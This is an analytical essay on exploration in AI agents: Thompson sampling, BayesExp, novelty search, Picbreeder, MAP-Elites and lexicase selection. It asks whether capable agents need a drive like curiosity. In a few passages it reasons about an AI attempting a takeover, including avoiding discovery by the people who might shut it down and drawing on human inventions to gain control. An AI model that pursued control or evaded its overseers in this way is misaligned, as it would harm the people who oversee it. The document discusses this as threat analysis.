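One fix is to make the agent's decisions partly random. In *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent picks one possible world at random, with probabilities that match its current beliefs. It acts for a while as if that world were real, updates its beliefs based on what happens, and picks again. An agent that thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of rain would carry an umbrella on one day in five, even if never carrying one would be more sensible.

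In the example with two machines, an agent that uses Thompson sampling and draws a new world every turn has a 20 per cent chance of testing the second machine on each turn, so on average it does so on the fifth. The calculating agent tests it at once. But at a probability of 0.01 per cent, the calculating agent with 1,000 turns never tests it, whereas the agent using Thompson sampling has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so in that time, and is practically certain to if it runs long enough. With a dogmatic prior, an agent using Thompson sampling would also now and then draw a world without hell, leave its routine and find out that nothing terrible happened.

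Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that, with this method, the agent's expected shortfall, compared with the best it could do from its current position, shrinks towards zero in every environment to which it gave some probability at the start. That initial probability matters because an agent that is certain the second machine is worthless will never draw a world in which the machine has value.

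The randomness can lose the agent a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a row of slot machines in which the first pays slightly less than 1, exactly one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose there are a hundred of these others and the first machine pays 0.99. The sensible choice is to keep playing the first machine, which over a hundred pulls earns only 1 point less than playing the best machine from the start. Thompson sampling instead tries the others until it finds the one that pays 1, which takes about fifty pulls and loses about 50 points.

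Another repair looks much more like curiosity. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, calculates how much it can expect to learn by exploring. Whenever that amount is above a gradually falling threshold, the agent stops pursuing reward for a while and acts to learn as much as it can. During these periods it seeks information for its own sake, which is close to a drive as defined here. Like Thompson sampling, BayesExp eventually performs well in a very wide range of environments, though the exact guarantees differ.

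Thompson sampling repairs AIXI without the drive-like exploration of BayesExp, which weakens the case that an agent needs a drive. It gives no weight to novelty or information, and at every moment the agent is pursuing reward in a world that might be the real one. Even the agent that is certain the second machine is worthless can manage without a drive if its developer adds a rule that it must try a random option once in every hundred turns. In this example the rule costs at most 1 per cent of the agent's income. Random single steps are much less useful when success takes a long series of correct ones, particularly in a *deceptive landscape*, a problem in which steps that raise the score lead away from the best solution.

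### Exploring too much

An agent that leaves its routine to check whether hell exists is in serious trouble if it does. Cohen and colleagues prove that this danger is unavoidable for any agent that explores enough to end up acting optimally in every computable environment. Such an agent is certain to be eventually destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They explain the second term by pointing to mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient that ability. The term fits because a person with no access to anything dangerous could do very little.

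The proof rests on a result that Cohen and colleagues call the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose an agent has pressed a button a thousand times without benefit and decides never to press it again. In some possible world, the next press brings maximum reward for ever, and the agent's observations so far fit that world as well as its own. An agent that never presses the button again would do badly in that world, so it isn't optimal in every environment. The same is true of every action and series of actions, so the agent has to keep trying all of them for as long as the opportunity recurs. If one of them carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction each time, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five hundred tries. The proof assumes that the real world doesn't offer the agent nearly perfect rewards for ever, since an agent that had them could safely stop exploring.

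This happens to both Thompson sampling and BayesExp, but it need not happen to AIXI, which can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. That seems reasonable to Cohen and colleagues. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful, but he never tried it.

The theorem concerns an agent that runs forever and has to do well in every world a computer could simulate, including worlds where the laws of physics suddenly change. An agent could run a company or overthrow a government without meeting that standard. It could explore where mistakes do little harm and hold back where they could be serious, as people do when they try new restaurants but avoid eating mushrooms they don't recognize. Still, the theorem counts against the idea that more curiosity always makes an agent more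 capable. An AI attempting a takeover would be surrounded by people who might shut it down, and trying things simply because they were new would make it more likely to be discovered.

An agent can also let others take the risks. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and rarely hands over control. It has no urge to try things for itself. A language model similarly benefits from its training text, which records what happened when many people tried things.

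### The cost of the calculation

Calculating the exact value of information quickly becomes impractical as an agent plans further ahead. Suppose an agent has two slot machines, and each pull either wins or loses. Every turn can go four ways (two machines, two results), so twenty turns can unfold in 4²⁰ ways, which is about 1.1 trillion. The order of the results doesn't matter in this problem, so the agent can just count the wins and losses on each machine, which leaves only 10,626 possible tallies. A long project seldom allows this shortcut, because the order of events usually matters. For example, hiring an engineer before raising money leads to a different company from raising money first.

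Open-ended tasks add another difficulty because the agent may not know all its options. The agent in the example knew there was a second machine, but someone starting a business can't calculate the value of testing an idea they haven't thought of.

The argument from calculation is weakest at this point, but it can still be defended, because an agent can estimate the value of looking for new ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the textbook formula adds up the benefits of specific answers, but that a mind with the general concept can also estimate how often a certain kind of search is useful. A founder who knows that a day spent talking to customers usually produces one good idea can decide whether to spend the day that way without knowing what the idea will be. The estimate is only as good as the experience behind it, which has to come from the agent's own past, other people's records or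 its training.

### Is a rule of thumb a drive?

Exact calculation takes so much computation that any real agent will rely on approximations. In people, boredom and curiosity may be among them, if these feelings signal the value of information, as Geana, Wilson and colleagues also suggest in *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem*. An AI would need approximations too, and one could argue that these would amount to drives.

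Whether it would be depends on how the agent uses it. The upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus for unfamiliar options, but its formula doesn't include the number of pulls left. With the scores in the earlier example, a player following the rule would still choose B (1.18) over A (0.83) on the last pull, even though B has paid less on average and the player can no longer use anything it learns. An agent that always acts on this score therefore has something very like a taste for novelty, even if it feels nothing.

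A different agent could use the same formula as a tool. It would follow the score until the last pull because working out the exact answer takes too long, then ignore the bonus on that pull because the bonus no longer serves its purpose. This agent has no drive, just as a cook who sets a timer has no desire to hear it ring. The two agents behave identically until the last pull.

Even if a rule that favours the unfamiliar counts as a drive, an agent can explore without one, because Thompson sampling has no such rule. Defining "drive" broadly enough to include Thompson sampling would make the claim that exploration requires a drive trivial, just as a very broad definition of boredom does.

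## Why can pursuing a goal directly fail?

Pursuing a goal directly can fail when a problem is deceptive, meaning that the steps that lead to the goal look like mistakes. Experiments on such problems provide the best evidence that seeking novelty can succeed where pursuing a goal fails.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart is the most direct way to try to free them, but it tightens the tube. The wearer first has to push the fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck.

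### A trap made of five bits

Computer scientists often test search programs on a small artificial trap, a string of five bits that can each be 0 or 1. *Effective linkage learning using low-order statistics and clustering* (2007) gives the scoring rule:

score = 5 if all five bits are 1, and otherwise 4 − (number of ones)

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

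A simple program called a hill climber scores every string it can reach by changing one bit, moves to the one with the highest score, and stops when no change would raise the score. Suppose it starts at 11000, which scores 2. Adding a third 1 would lower the score to 1, and removing a 1 would raise it to 3, so the climber removes one. It then removes the other, reaches 00000 with a score of 4, and stops. The best string, 11111, is five changes away, and the score would fall to 3, 2, 1 and 0 before rising to 5.

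The climber succeeds only if it starts with at least four ones. From 11110, for example, changing the last bit raises the score from 0 to 5, more than any other change would. Five strings have exactly four ones and one has five, so the climber succeeds from 6 of the 32 possible starting strings.

Ten of these blocks joined together make a string of 50 bits, whose score is the sum of the block scores. The climber reaches the top score only if it starts well in every block, which has a probability of (6/32)¹⁰, or about 5 in 100 million. Otherwise it ends up at one of 1,023 dead ends, the best of which score 49 out of 50. Random changes are then little help. A program that flips each bit with a probability of 1 in 50 would turn one particular block of zeros into ones, and leave the rest of the string alone, about once in 780 million tries.

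The score in this problem accurately measures what the program is supposed to maximise. The climber fails because it accepts a step only if the score goes up straight away.

### Rewarding difference instead of progress

Lehman and Stanley responded to deception by no longer rewarding progress toward the goal. Their algorithm, novelty search, is a type of evolutionary algorithm. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the highest-scoring ones with random changes called mutations, and repeat this over many generations. In novelty search, a candidate scores well by behaving differently from earlier candidates, whether or not it is closer to the goal.

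The algorithm works as follows:

1. A researcher decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the description could be the place where the robot ends up.
2. The program tests each candidate and records its behaviour.
3. The program finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them.
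4. If the novelty is above a set threshold, the program adds the behaviour to the archive, which discourages the search from going back to old ground.
5. The most novel candidates become the parents of new ones, and the program returns to the second step.

The formula for novelty is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μᵢ is the i-th most similar behaviour on record, and dist measures how different two behaviours are. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. Suppose instead that k is 3, and a robot stops in a crowded corner where the three nearest earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres away. Its novelty is 2. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, 10, 12 and 14 metres from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 12. The second robot is more likely to have offspring, even if it stopped much further from the exit.

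The program does check whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only so that it knows when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley argue that the world limits how many different things a candidate can do, which keeps the search from producing endless useless variations. A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways, and once the search has found them, the robot has to stay on its feet to do anything new. Their version of the algorithm also starts with small neural networks and gradually adds to them, so it tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

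Another objection is that novelty is just one more objective. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective normally specifies a region the search should reach, whereas what counts as novel depends on where the search has already been. Whether novelty is called an objective matters little for the question of drives, because novelty search rewards newness for its own sake and is therefore close to a pure novelty drive.

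### Robots in a maze

Lehman and Stanley tested the algorithm on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends close to the exit. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed the direction of the exit. A small neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. The researchers compared three ways of choosing which networks to copy:

- Goal-based search favoured robots that finished closer to the exit in a straight line.
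- Novelty search favoured robots that finished far from where others had finished.
- Random selection gave every robot a random score.

All other settings were the same. The researchers ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 robot trials per run.

In the medium maze, novelty search and goal-based search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and goal-based search needed 56,334. Random selection succeeded in 21 of the 40 runs.

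The hard maze was more deceptive because a robot had to move well away from the exit before reaching it. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs. Goal-based search, which rewarded robots for getting closer to the exit, solved it in 3, no better than random selection, which solved it in 4. Under goal-based search, the robots that scored well were in dead ends, so the program kept copying them.

Novelty search still worked after several changes to its design. With the archive limited to 250 behaviours, it solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. It did about as well when the description of a robot's behaviour included 200 points along its route, although this made the number of possible behaviours vastly larger. But it succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs when the description was just the robot's distance from the exit, because the program no longer treated a robot in an unexplored corridor as new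 if another had stopped in a dead end at the same distance from the exit.

Removing two outer walls from the hard maze hurt novelty search more. It succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for goal-based search, a difference small enough to be chance. Robots could leave the maze and cross the empty space outside, where each slight change in direction led somewhere new. Novelty search kept rewarding these robots although they had learned nothing about getting around walls.

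A person would soon tire of walking across an empty field in slightly different directions. The result therefore somewhat supports the idea that a drive must be selective, as human boredom is, to be much use in an unbounded world. But the researchers didn't test a more selective drive in the open maze, so the experiment doesn't show that one would have worked, or that it would need to resemble human boredom.

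The successful robots usually drove straight through the maze to the exit. The search that produced them favored novelty, but the robots did not need to seek it themselves.

### Learning to walk

Novelty search also did better on a task in which the dead ends were less obvious. Lehman and Stanley simulated a two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Early robots fell over, but those that lunged forward first covered more ground than those that moved their legs back and forth and fell on the spot. Goal-based search therefore rewarded lunging, even though the leg movement was closer to walking.

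For novelty search, the researchers described each robot's behaviour by the position of its centre of mass at every second. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for goal-based search. The best robot from any novelty run walked 13.7 metres, against 6.8 for goal-based runs. More than 40 per cent of the goal-based runs converged on robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80 per cent of the novelty runs produced a repeating gait.

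Novelty search had a smaller advantage in the walking task than in the hard maze. Goal-based search still produced robots that moved forward, and the results of novelty search varied more from run to run. Lehman and Stanley also note that novelty search does not tend to improve a solution once it has found one, and they suggest using a goal-based method to refine its discoveries. An agent that needed a robot to walk as far as possible would have a good reason to use both.

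### Images that nobody was looking for

Picbreeder was a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, picked the most appealing, and got mutated copies of it to choose from next. Each image came from a small neural network that calculated the brightness of every point from its position. Visitors could also continue from images that others had published. They found pictures resembling butterflies, cars and a skull, though most possible images are shapeless blobs.

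In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) chose six of these images and tried to evolve each one again on purpose. They used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm, but replaced the human visitors with a program that favoured images resembling the target. They did 20 runs for each target, with up to 30,000 generations of 150 images each.

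| Target | Generations in the original discovery | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

People had reached the skull after seeing roughly 1,100 images along its line of descent. The program never reached it, even though each run produced up to 4.5 million images. When the program did succeed with other images, its networks were clumsier. Its re-evolved crescents needed 26 connections on average, compared with 7 for the original.

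Woolley and Stanley tested whether the program failed because it was bad at judging resemblance. They gave it the right network structure for the simple pattern and left it to find only the connection strengths, which it did in 19 of 20 runs. They also argue that a better measure of resemblance would have made matters worse. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A program that was very good at recognising skulls would have discarded them all, whereas people kept them because they liked them.

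This is a striking demonstration of deception, but the comparison is uneven. Picbreeder's visitors could stop at anything that caught their eye. Woolley and Stanley then chose targets from what the visitors had found, and the search had to reach those exact images. They accept that breeding the skull again would be virtually impossible even for a person. They conclude that people should judge such a process by whether it keeps producing interesting things, not by whether it can produce the same thing twice, but that standard doesn't help someone who needs a particular image.

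The experiment also both introduced a target and removed the people, who had brought a lifetime's experience of faces and animals to every choice. Their sense of what was interesting was useful on Picbreeder, which is some evidence in favour of a human-like drive, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that drive from the effect of their knowledge.

### The case against objectives

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley draw a much broader conclusion from these experiments: "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves". An ambitious goal usually depends on intermediate discoveries, which they call stepping stones, and these seldom resemble the goal. The more ambitious the goal, the less useful apparent progress is as a guide to reaching it. They point out that evolution produced humans from flatworm-like ancestors without aiming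 at humans, and that art, mathematics and technology advance without any single final goal.

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) extends the argument to human achievement in general and recommends serendipity and playful exploration over fixed objectives. The forum post *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* uses the computer as an example. Someone trying to build one a thousand years ago would probably not have started by researching vacuum tubes, yet the first electronic computers depended on them.

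If this is true of every ambitious goal, an AI that cares only about gaining control has a serious problem. It would ignore whatever did not look like a step towards control, and so miss the discoveries it needed.

The history of technology supports this conclusion less than it may seem to. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephones, and other engineers then used them to speed up calculation. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that technology advances through many different and conflicting individual goals, rather than through one goal for the whole of society. People pursuing separate goals can therefore produce stepping stones to a goal that none of them has, and a newcomer with that goal can use them. An AI would start with access to everything people have already invented.

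Novelty search also has trouble with ambitious goals. In another experiment, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes of increasing difficulty and evolved small programs to steer a robot through them. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than goal-based search or random selection, but all three did worse as the mazes got harder. None could reliably solve many of the mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 steps. The researchers call novelty search "no panacea" and suggest that trying to reach some specific goals from a random starting point may be futile with any of these methods.

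### Copying the skull

Later work showed that a program can reach the skull by aiming at it. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error, then adjusts all the connections to reduce the error, rather than trying random mutations. Gradient descent failed on the skull network's original, irregular structure. After Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network into regular layers, it reproduced the image exactly, starting from random connection strengths. The failure in 2011 therefore depended on the search method and the form of the network as well as on having a target.

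Kumar and colleagues argue that the copy nevertheless has a worse internal structure. In the Picbreeder network, the same parts produce both sides of the skull, and changing a single connection can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, the two sides come from a tangle of separate parts, and changing a connection distorts the picture. The researchers call this tangled structure a *fractured entangled representation* and compare it to messy computer code with the same instructions pasted into many places. Although the copy's picture matches the original perfectly, its network would be a poor starting point for drawing a different face.

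Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the order of discovery. Picbreeder's visitors found symmetry first, then something like a face, then the skull, so each discovery built on the last. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished image. They connect this to boredom: a child who is learning to count finds calculus boring or incomprehensible and ignores it, while a language model is trained on both at the same time. They suspect that large models have tangled representations too, which might make them less creative where training examples are scarce. Their evidence includes GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could add up pencils and pens but not chickens and ducks. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake, but they say it is unclear whether its representation had improved or its training had covered more cases.

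Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the tangle affects further learning. They repeatedly trained networks to open and close the skull's mouth, using only part of the image, and checked what happened to the rest. After 30 rounds, the Picbreeder network still drew a recognisable skull, while the face drawn by the ordinary copy had decayed. The butterfly and apple networks showed the same advantage. The advantage disappeared when the new task was to paint an X on one side of the skull, which did not fit how the network represented the face.

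These results suggest that training a system directly towards one target may make the next one harder to reach, even if the system reaches the first. That would matter in a long project, where each stage depends on the last.

But training toward a goal can also produce a good representation. Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks to imitate the internal organisation of the Picbreeder ones, and these forgot less than ordinary copies, though more than the originals. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes the more general method of adding a term to the training objective to encourage regular representations like Picbreeder's. If that works, developers could get much of the benefit of searching without a goal by giving the system a better objective.

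### What a map would change

Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment comes close to testing whether drives are necessary. When they replaced the reward for novelty with a reward for progress and kept the other settings the same, the search stalled. To show that a drive is necessary, they would also have had to find that goal-based search still stalled with better planning and memory, which they did not test. Novelty search also had an archive of past behaviour that goal-based search lacked.

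Unlike many agents, both methods also had no way to work out which change to try next. The program altered a neural network at random, recorded where the robot stopped, and used a single number to decide whether to copy the network. It didn't analyze why a robot had hit a wall, and its next mutation was as random as the last. Lehman and Stanley stress that the task "is not pathfinding", because the program was searching for a network that could steer a robot, not for a route through the maze. They add that such a program can't deliberately target unexplored territory, since it can't predict which mutation would lead there.

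Someone lost in a hedge maze can search all of it without walking any passage more than twice if they chalk a mark in each passage on the way in and on the way back. Once the marks show that the direct way is closed, they will turn away from the exit, even if they have no curiosity about the maze and only want to get out.

This person has the same goal as the goal-based search but a better way of judging progress. *Abandoning Objectives* attributes the failures in the maze to the pursuit of the objective itself. But the objective was to reach the exit, and the straight-line distance to it was only a rough measure of how much of the journey was left. An agent with a map can instead measure the shortest route that is still open. By that measure, a dead end beside the exit is far from it, so the maze is no longer deceptive.

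An agent can also avoid the five-bit trap if it knows the problem's structure. If it knows that the 50 bits come in ten independent blocks, it can try all 32 versions of each block in turn, which takes 320 tries. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (Qiao and Gallagher, 2024) proves a similar result for an evolutionary algorithm on a closely related problem with m blocks of k bits. When GOMEA knows which bits belong together, the number of tries it needs grows, with high probability, no faster than m³2ᵏ. For simple mutation, the paper gives an upper bound that grows as ln(m) × (mk)ᵏ. With ten blocks of five bits, and ignoring constant factors, the two bounds are 32,000 and about 720 million tries. GOMEA starts with a large and varied population but does not reward novelty.

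An agent may also be able to work out the structure for itself. *iBOA* (Pelikan, Sastry and Goldberg, 2008) describes an algorithm that generates a few strings, compares the best with the worst, and gradually builds a statistical model of which bits depend on each other, using only the score. Lehman and Stanley object that methods like this lose their advantage when the score contains too little information about the solution.

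Their wider thesis therefore still applies to whatever an agent's model doesn't cover. An engineer in 1850 who wanted to build a computer could have studied every known technology without seeing that vacuum tubes would matter. A record of failed attempts would have kept the engineer from repeating them, but it would not have shown what to try next.

Exploring without a direction can still be a way to reach a goal. Lehman and Stanley used novelty search to get a robot through a maze, and stopped each run when a robot reached the exit. An agent that cared only about its goal could use the same kind of search to reach it.

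## Is novelty-seeking what makes these methods work?

Novelty search rewards candidates for being different, keeps a record of what earlier candidates did, and develops many candidates side by side. Any of these features could explain its success in the maze. Researchers have since built methods that keep some of these features and drop others, and some of these methods avoid getting stuck on deceptive problems even though they give little or no reward for novelty.

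### Keeping the best of every kind

Quality-diversity algorithms look for many different solutions, each good of its kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the most popular one, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features in which solutions can differ. For robot designs, the performance could be speed and the features height and weight. The features form a grid, with one cell for tall, heavy robots, another for tall, light ones, and so on. The algorithm then works as follows:

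1. The program generates some random solutions and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps only the best.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a randomly altered copy of the solution there.
3. It measures the copy's features and performance.
4. If the matching cell is empty, the copy goes in. Otherwise the copy replaces the occupant only if it performs better.
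5. The program returns to the second step.

The five-bit trap, where the best string is 11111 but a hill climber usually ends up at 00000, shows why this helps. Suppose that MAP-Elites starts there, flips one random bit at a time, and uses the number of ones as its only feature. The grid is then a single row of six cells, which might look like this after a while:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
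|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String in the cell | 00000 | 01000 | 01100 | 01101 | 11101 | (empty) |
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |

The string 11101 has the worst possible score. A program that ranked all the strings together would discard it, but MAP-Elites keeps it because no other string with four ones does better. Eventually MAP-Elites picks this string, flips its only zero and gets 11111.

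This takes 43.5 tries on average, which is slower than random guessing, since there are only 32 strings. But in a 20-bit trap of the same shape, MAP-Elites needs about 1,100 tries on average, while random guessing needs about a million.

The choice of feature matters. If the only feature were the first bit, the grid would have two cells. The program would fill them with 00000 and 10000 and then get stuck, because any single change to either string would produce one that scores no better than the string already in its cell.

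MAP-Elites favours novelty only by letting any solution fill an empty cell. It doesn't favour unusual solutions when selecting which to copy, and once the grid is full, it keeps solutions based on performance alone.

Lehman and Stanley had earlier combined novelty with performance differently, in a method called novelty search with local competition. Each candidate gets one score for its distance from its 15 nearest neighbours and another for how well it performs compared with them. If all candidates competed on speed alone, even the fastest bacterium would lose to a bear. Local competition lets it do well by beating other bacteria.

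Both methods bring back the goal that novelty search left out. Mouret and Clune compared them by evolving neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". They ran each method 20 times, along with random sampling and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. MAP-Elites found the best networks and filled the most cells. It even beat the ordinary algorithm, which selected only for performance, at finding a single top performer. Novelty search with local competition, which rewards novelty much more directly than MAP-Elites does, filled fewer cells than random sampling, and Mouret and Clune could not explain why. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

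They also traced the ancestors of four of the successful networks and found that the lines of descent often passed through distant parts of the grid. A solution that was good of its kind in one region had led to a better one elsewhere.

*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes local competition as the core of all quality-diversity algorithms. It rewrites MAP-Elites as an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with one extra step, in which the best solution in each cell keeps its score and the others get minus infinity. Weight classes in boxing similarly let a good flyweight have a career without having to beat heavyweights, even if nobody prefers small boxers.

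### A robot that recovers from damage

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used this kind of map to prepare a six-legged robot for injury. Thirty-six numbers defined each gait, and its features were the shares of time that each leg spent on the ground. With five levels for each leg, the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A program simulated millions of gaits in advance and filled about 13,000 cells, each with the fastest gait it found for that cell.

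The researchers then damaged the real robot in four ways, from shortening one leg to removing two. A standard hand-designed gait, which had moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second, now moved it at only 0.03 to 0.05. The robot picked a promising gait from the map, tried it, measured its speed and revised its predictions for similar gaits. It typically found a good replacement in about a minute, after eight tries. Its new gaits reached 0.21 metres per second with one leg missing and 0.17 with two missing. When the researchers applied the same kind of trial and error directly to the 36 numbers, without the map, the robot found no gait that worked.

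The robot chose which gaits to test using both their predicted speed and the uncertainty of that prediction, much like the upper confidence bound rule. It stopped as soon as a gait reached more than 90 per cent of the best speed it still expected from any gait. It explored only to walk well, whereas a robot that sought novelty would have had a reason to keep trying gaits. This is an example of a single agent abandoning a failing approach without anything like boredom, but it is a narrow one, because the map already contained the robot's options, and nobody can list all the options in advance for an open-ended task.

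### Coverage and memory

Novelty search may succeed because it spreads its attempts evenly. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search* that in the long run the algorithm behaves like a uniform random search of the behaviour space, the set of everything a candidate could do. In the maze, this would make a robot equally likely to stop anywhere on the floor. If the area around the exit made up 1 per cent of the floor, about one robot in a hundred would stop there, even if the way to it led through misleading turns.

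The program can't directly pick behaviors evenly at random, because it can't predict which behavior a mutation will produce. On this account, rewarding novelty is an indirect way to get even coverage. The argument rests on a model that Doncieux and colleagues checked against one classic experiment. The model describes the long run, so it doesn't guarantee even coverage in a search of limited length.

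*Desperately Searching for Something* (Bowman and Grindrod, 2022) responds that a search with a memory should do better than a random one, at least in some ways. In one example, a program had to find 16-bit strings that all differed enough from one another. Random changes worked well at first, but for the last few strings it was much more efficient to go through the remaining possibilities one by one, which an agent can do with only a list.

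Rewarding novelty may have benefits besides even coverage. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) reports that the algorithm keeps favouring candidates whose offspring behave in many different ways, long after it has reached the limits of what is possible. Such a population should adapt more easily to a new task, which is a point in favour of rewarding novelty itself.

These methods also rely heavily on the archive, because a preference for novelty can be of limited use without a good memory of past behaviours. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, tested novelty search on a problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a spiral. Without an archive, the candidates usually drifted to the outer edge and stayed there. They covered the whole spiral only when the researchers measured distance along it and used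 mutations that didn't favour the outside, and both adjustments are impractical in real problems. With an archive of unlimited size, the algorithm covered the spiral without these adjustments, because the stored outer positions eventually made the inner ones count as new again. Archives of 50 to 200 entries were too small, and consistent success required more than 1,000.

Novelty search can also stall. In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) tested a simplified version in an unbounded space. The program kept adding entries to its archive, but after a while it was only filling gaps in areas it had already covered. This happened within 500 generations with each of seven combinations of population size and number of offspring. Wiegand measured novelty by differences between the candidates' genes, not their behaviour, so the result may not carry over to every use of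 the algorithm.

The formula for novelty also appears in software that has nothing to do with curiosity. Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Selection-Expansion* that some motion planners, which find a path for a robot from one position to another, use the same calculation. The planner stores the positions it has reached, gives priority to continuing from those furthest from their neighbours, and adds each new position it reaches. Go-Explore, an algorithm for learning agents, has a similar cycle. The planner uses the formula only as a means of reaching a target position.

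### A proof that variety can help

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) proves that MAP-Elites can beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm on two families of hard problems. One is choosing a limited number of items to maximize their combined value, when each extra item tends to add less than the one before. The other is meeting every requirement in a set at the lowest cost.

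Suppose a river has 11 towns on its west bank and 19 on its east bank, with a ferry route between every western town and every eastern one, making 209 routes. Eleven inspectors can each check all the routes that use one town. They check all 209 routes if they all work on the west bank, but only 11 × 11 = 121 if they all work on the east bank. Moving one or two of them from the east bank to the west lowers the total to 119, moving three returns it to 121, and moving four raises it to 125. A search that makes small changes and keeps only the highest totals can therefore get stuck with every inspector in the east.

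Qian and colleagues use the number of chosen items as the feature for MAP-Elites. Here, that is the number of inspectors at work. The best post for one inspector is a western town, which has 19 routes against 11 for an eastern one. The best posts for two inspectors are both in the west, and this pattern continues up to eleven inspectors, so the solution in each cell is a step towards the solution in the next.

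They prove that, for problems with diminishing returns, MAP-Elites reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible value in an expected time that grows fairly slowly with the number of items. They also construct cases like the one with the ferries, in which the ordinary algorithm's expected time to get much beyond half of the best value grows exponentially.

The comparison is fair in that both algorithms use the same population size and the same kind of mutation. But the theorem also assumes a feature that suits the problem, and it shows that the ordinary algorithm does badly only on certain cases. Even there, the average is enormous because of extremely unlikely runs in which copies of one bad solution take over the whole population, so a typical run could still go well.

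The proof also shows that these problems can be solved without variety. It relies on MAP-Elites being able to follow the same path as a *greedy algorithm*, which at each step adds the item that raises the score most. A planner who starts with no inspectors and sends each one wherever they add the most routes will put all eleven in the west without considering a variety of plans.

### Splitting the goal

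The strongest evidence against a need for novelty comes from Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*. They kept the goal, split it into as many as 64 smaller ones, and chose which candidates to copy by a method called lexicase selection:

1. The program puts the objectives in a random order.
2. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first objective.
3. Among those, it keeps only the ones that do best on the next objective, and so on, until one candidate is left or there are no more objectives. If several candidates are left at the end, it picks one at random.
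4. It reshuffles the objectives and repeats the process to choose the next parent.

Suppose three candidates are scored on three objectives. The first scores 9, 2 and 3, the second scores 2, 9 and 4, and the third scores 6 on all of them. If the program added up the scores, the third candidate would win every time with a total of 18. Lexicase selection instead considers the objectives in random order, and each candidate wins when the objective on which it beats the others comes first, so each becomes a parent about a third of the time. The first two candidates survive because each has the highest score on one objective, and the program never checks whether they are unusual.

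The researchers compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites on the knight's tour problem, in which a chess knight must visit every square of the board exactly once. The score was the number of squares visited before the first mistake. This problem is deceptive because a path that misses only one square may look nothing like a complete tour. The researchers divided the board into 4, 16 or 64 regions and counted the visited squares in each region as a separate objective. Both methods tested the same number of candidates and used the same mutations. With 16 or 64 objectives, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites.

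Researchers scored robots in a deceptive maze on their progress towards the exit, and split each robot's score by the region where it made that progress. A robot that moves five metres away from the exit in one region and then two metres towards it in another has a total score of minus three, but it may be the best robot so far in the second region. Lexicase selection solved the maze faster than MAP-Elites did when it used the separate scores, but failed when it used a single undivided score.

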